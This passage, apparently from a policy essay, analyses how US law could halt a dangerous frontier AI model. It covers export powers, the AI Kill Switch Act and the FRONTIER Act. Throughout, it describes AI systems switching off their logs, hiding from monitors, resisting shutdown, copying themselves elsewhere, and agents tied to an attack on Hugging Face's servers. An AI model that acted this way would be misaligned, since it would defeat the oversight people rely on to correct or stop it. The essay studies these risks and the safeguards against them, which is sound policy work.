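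Now suppose the company calls the Commerce Department at noon. Officials could do several things lawfully that day:

- They could ask the company to pause training, and it might well agree.
- Government experts could test the model, if the company let them.
- Officials could warn hospitals and banks about the weaknesses the engineers had found, which might do more immediate good than any order to the developer.
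- Commerce could send a letter by evening requiring a licence before any foreign person got access. That would take foreign staff off the project and stop the company from sending the weights abroad, but its American staff could carry on training.
- FTC lawyers could ask a judge to restrain a company that was "about to violate" the law on unfair practices. They would have to show that injury to consumers was likely, and they would be lucky to have the evidence ready that week.

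The FBI could ask questions, but it could not get a search warrant without probable cause to believe that someone had committed a crime. If the president simply ordered the company to stop, the company might obey at first, but it would have a strong case if it sued.

A halt on Monday would therefore depend mainly on the company's consent. Most developers would probably agree, because a model that switches off its own logs threatens them too. The system is weakest against a developer that disagrees about the danger or fears a rival will overtake it. That developer is also the least likely to alert officials, and if it doesn't, it could keep training the model for months without their knowledge.

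### Misuse, loss of control and faster AI research

Existing law deals best with people who misuse a model to attack computers or make a biological weapon. The attacker has criminal intent, so prosecutors have many offences they can charge, and the fear of prison deters some people. The voluntary review gives officials a chance to find dangerous hacking skills before a model is released. The government has no comparable threshold for biological weapons, but it controls some of the materials. For instance, laboratories must register before they may keep anthrax and certain other pathogens. A terrorist with good instructions would therefore still have to obtain or make the pathogen, whereas a hacker with a good model may need only an internet connection.

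Loss of control is harder to address because the threat of prison cannot deter the system carrying out the attack. The law can still influence the developer beforehand and let investigators clean up afterwards. In August 2023 the FBI took control of Qakbot, a botnet of about 700,000 infected computers, and with a judge's permission used it to send out a program that removed the malware. The government could try something similar against the kind of botnet Amodei fears. However, a capable AI system might devise new ways to resist removal, which Qakbot's software could not do. The judge would also need probable cause to believe that a crime had been committed, which would be difficult to establish if investigators already knew that no person had intended the attack.

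The law is weakest against AI that speeds up the development of more capable AI, the first of Amodei's reasons for slowing down. A company that uses its newest model to design the next one has no customer to deceive and no victim, and if only Americans do the work, it may export nothing. No federal offence or licence requirement covers this work. If Congress has renewed the relevant part of the Defense Production Act, the president might be able to use it to ask for reports on the work, but not to forbid it.

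This third danger also weakens the government's answers to the other two, because every legal power takes time to use. A year-long investigation will produce findings about models the company replaced long before. Even a 30-day review could come too late if the developer has already built a much stronger model for its own use.

### Is a new law premature?

The best evidence for leaving the law alone is that in June, Commerce found a statute it could use and acted within days, even though Congress had never considered a product like Fable 5. A detailed law drafted a year earlier would be very unlikely to have anticipated the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found. It would also have had to define the models it covered, probably by the computing power used to train them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, a fixed threshold will miss them.

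*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, an Institute for Law & AI article about AI systems the government itself uses, supports part of this argument. It argues that Congress cannot foresee all the design choices that affect a system's safety, and that judging a particular system is much easier. That favours officials who can decide case by case. But the article also argues that relying on the executive branch's good faith is just as unwise, and proposes that Congress approve the riskiest government uses one at a time. That would be far too slow for private models, which companies release every few weeks.

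Rules also have drawbacks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* attributes the federal government's opposition to state AI laws to a concern that overregulation would discourage development. Large companies can afford compliance staff more easily than the start-ups that might replace them, so a badly designed law could leave the same few companies in control of a dangerous technology.

People who think existing law is inadequate can also point to June. Officials acted only after the public had Fable 5, and relied on a doubtful reading of export law. The next company might challenge that reading in court or have no foreign users.

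Discretion is a weakness too, because officials can choose not to use any of their powers. A developer with a dangerous model might reasonably conclude that a president who calls the worst danger a hoax would not intervene. A duty that Congress imposed directly on companies would bind them whatever the president believed, though someone would still have to enforce it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls for binding standards and independent checks that developers meet them. The advocacy group concludes that the government must do the checking at first, because no market of independent private checkers exists yet.

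The worry about premature rules applies more to detailed safety standards than to a duty to report. A developer could tell the government at little cost that its model had been hiding from its monitors, and that duty would not go out of date when training methods changed. Officials also cannot use any of their faster powers until they know about the danger. A power to halt training is harder to justify, because a mistaken halt could cost a company billions of dollars and an official could abuse the power. The case for it depends largely on the safeguards, which the two main House bills handle differently.

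### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to ensure that people can turn off the most powerful AI systems. A supporter quoted by Lieu's office said that "no law guarantees" developers can shut down a system that malfunctions or slips out of control. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would make the Department of Homeland Security write rules requiring large developers to maintain the ability to shut down their systems and to cut off particular users. The bill covers systems built with more than $100 million of computing power, and companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

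Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a power to shut down or slow any model the government considers too dangerous. The text is narrower. Homeland Security could issue an order only after deciding that a "covered incident" had already occurred, for example that a system had:

- interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- hidden a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
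- pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend
- caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage through conduct nobody intended.

The San Francisco company's model turned off its logs, which might count as an incident under the bill, but its ability to break into banks would not. The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so Homeland Security could not act if the model had hidden from its monitors only in a test. The bill may not cover an unreleased model at all, because its definition of a covered company refers to technology that the company makes available to others. If the bill did apply, the company would have 15 days to report the incident, which is a long time when a model is evading its monitors.

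The same exclusion makes it unclear whether Lieu's published text would cover the July attack. OpenAI could argue that everything its agents did was part of a structured test, and the government could answer that the test did not include Hugging Face's servers. The text is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, so the drafters were probably not thinking of that case.

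Homeland Security would have to consult Commerce and the director of national intelligence before giving an order. It would also have to keep the order proportionate and report it to Congress. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and should get an answer within five days, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The company could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. Ignoring an order could cost it $20 million a day.

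Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said AI systems cannot yet take over computers on their own and resist being shut down, and that policymakers should require monitoring instead of a kill switch (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* warns that clever models may disable the switch, hide their motives or copy themselves elsewhere, and reports that researchers have already caught models trying all three. If Gates is right about today's systems, a shutdown requirement would be more reliable now than later. Developers would then also need good monitoring to notice trouble while the switch still worked.

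### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a more ambitious bill the same day with two more members from each party, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that views the bill favourably, says the bill developed from a draft of nearly 300 pages, which critics had attacked for overriding state laws.

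The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give federal officials much more information about what happens before release. Every frontier developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department. Unlike SB 53, the bill counts a loss of control as an incident even if nobody is hurt, so it would probably have covered the July attack. Large developers would also have to publish a safety plan, follow it, and pay for a yearly audit. About every three months, they would have to send Commerce a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use. Violations could cost $1 million a day.

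The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an outside organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. That organisation could see unredacted records and question staff, much like the embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan. It would report at least every six months and would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

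The outside organisation would decide whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. The test is sensible in principle, but a company that expects its model to cure diseases could use it to justify a lot of risk. The bill would also protect the organisations from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, even if they had approved the model. This might persuade more firms to take on the work, but the main legal pressure on them to be strict would then be the fear of losing their licence.

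Section 8 of the bill would give the commerce secretary emergency power to suspend or restrict a model's "development, deployment, or internal use" if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk, even if no attack had occurred. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does.

In the San Francisco example, the company would have to report the model's deception of its monitors within 72 hours if it happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Once the secretary knew, he could issue a provisional order the same day. He would normally have to give the company a chance to fix the problem first, but not if the danger was too urgent.

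A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The company could ask for a hearing within the first 10 days, and the secretary would have to hold it and decide within 30 days of receiving the request. He would have to disclose the information he had relied on and show that adequate evidence supported the order. A final order would require written findings and expire after 90 days unless he made new findings. The company could challenge the order as arbitrary in a federal court in Washington, whereas judges will barely consider that argument in cases about export controls. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to 10 years in prison.

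These safeguards are stronger than anything Anthropic had in June, but they have gaps. Until the secretary issued a final order, courts could hear only constitutional objections, so a company might lose a model for 45 days on weak evidence. Congress would get a copy of a provisional order within three days, but the secretary would not have to publish it. The bill also defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". A secretary could argue that a small chance of a distant disaster is a present risk, though a court might insist that "imminent" means more than that.

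The bill would make this section the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could still use export law for other reasons, such as the concern about foreign military intelligence that it cited in June, so officials might be tempted to describe a catastrophic risk as an espionage problem.

Even under the FRONTIER Act, a halt would depend on the secretary's judgement. The bill lets him order one but never requires it, even after an outside organisation has warned of imminent catastrophe. It does require him to lift an order once the danger has passed. A president who thought the warnings were a hoax could still decline to act, although it would be harder for him to deny having been warned.

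The emergency power would also only partly cover AI that speeds up AI research. The definition of catastrophic risk includes help with weapons, autonomous attacks or serious crimes, and escape from control, but not rapid self-improvement by itself. An order against one model would normally extend to later models trained substantially on its outputs, but it might not extend to a successor that the model designed if that successor was trained on different data. The regular summaries on internal use would still give officials some warning.

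In exchange, states could no longer make their own rules requiring developers to report catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or file incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois bill, SB 315, as targets. Generally applicable laws would survive, so California could probably continue its nuisance case against OpenAI. State attorneys general could request the federal reports and could sue over some violations of the new law.

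The federal system would also take time to build, but the emergency power has no such delay. Commerce would have 180 days to set up incident reporting and write its main rules, and large developers would have a year to publish their plans. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed organisation within a year after Commerce licensed the first one, a deadline that would fall perhaps 18 months or more after the bill became law.

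### The bills after the midterms

Neither bill has passed the House. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced, and lists no later action. Other proposals include an AI Incident Reporting Act, which Moran introduced in late June, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). The Stop Rogue AI Act, from one House member of each party, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for identifying AI agents and monitoring them in real time.

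Trump's September posts came at a bad moment for these bills. On 16 September, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the chance to pass anything before the November elections had essentially gone. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, according to *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had proposed requiring developers to ensure that people could shut down their systems in an emergency, but the Senate blocked his bill later in September.

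The elections gave Democrats control of both chambers. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a client note that the law firm WilmerHale published on 17 November, counts 256 Democratic seats in the House and 55 in the Senate. The firm expects a sharp rise in AI legislation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Giella that 81% of voters in his group's poll wanted candidates who support AI safety. He urged Democrats to pass the kill switch and incident reporting bills.

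Trump could still veto a bill backed by Democrats, and before the elections he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost. On WilmerHale's count, overriding a veto would take 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate, even if every Democrat voted to override. A bill would also usually need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so at least five Republicans would have to support it.

Trump might be more open to the FRONTIER Act than its subject suggests, because it would displace some state laws he opposes. But it would also limit his freedom to restrict models under other laws, and some Democrats may not want to give up state protections while he controls the federal agencies. The Center for American Progress calls both House bills early attempts at the problem.

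Any bill that Congress has not passed lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Committees can investigate without a new law or Trump's signature. WilmerHale expects Democrats to use hearings and subpoenas to ask what the government's civilian testers still do and how developers check models before release. A committee could demand the unpublished testing framework, or a company's records on a model still in training. But to know which records to request, its staff would need some reason to suspect that model, perhaps a call from an engineer.
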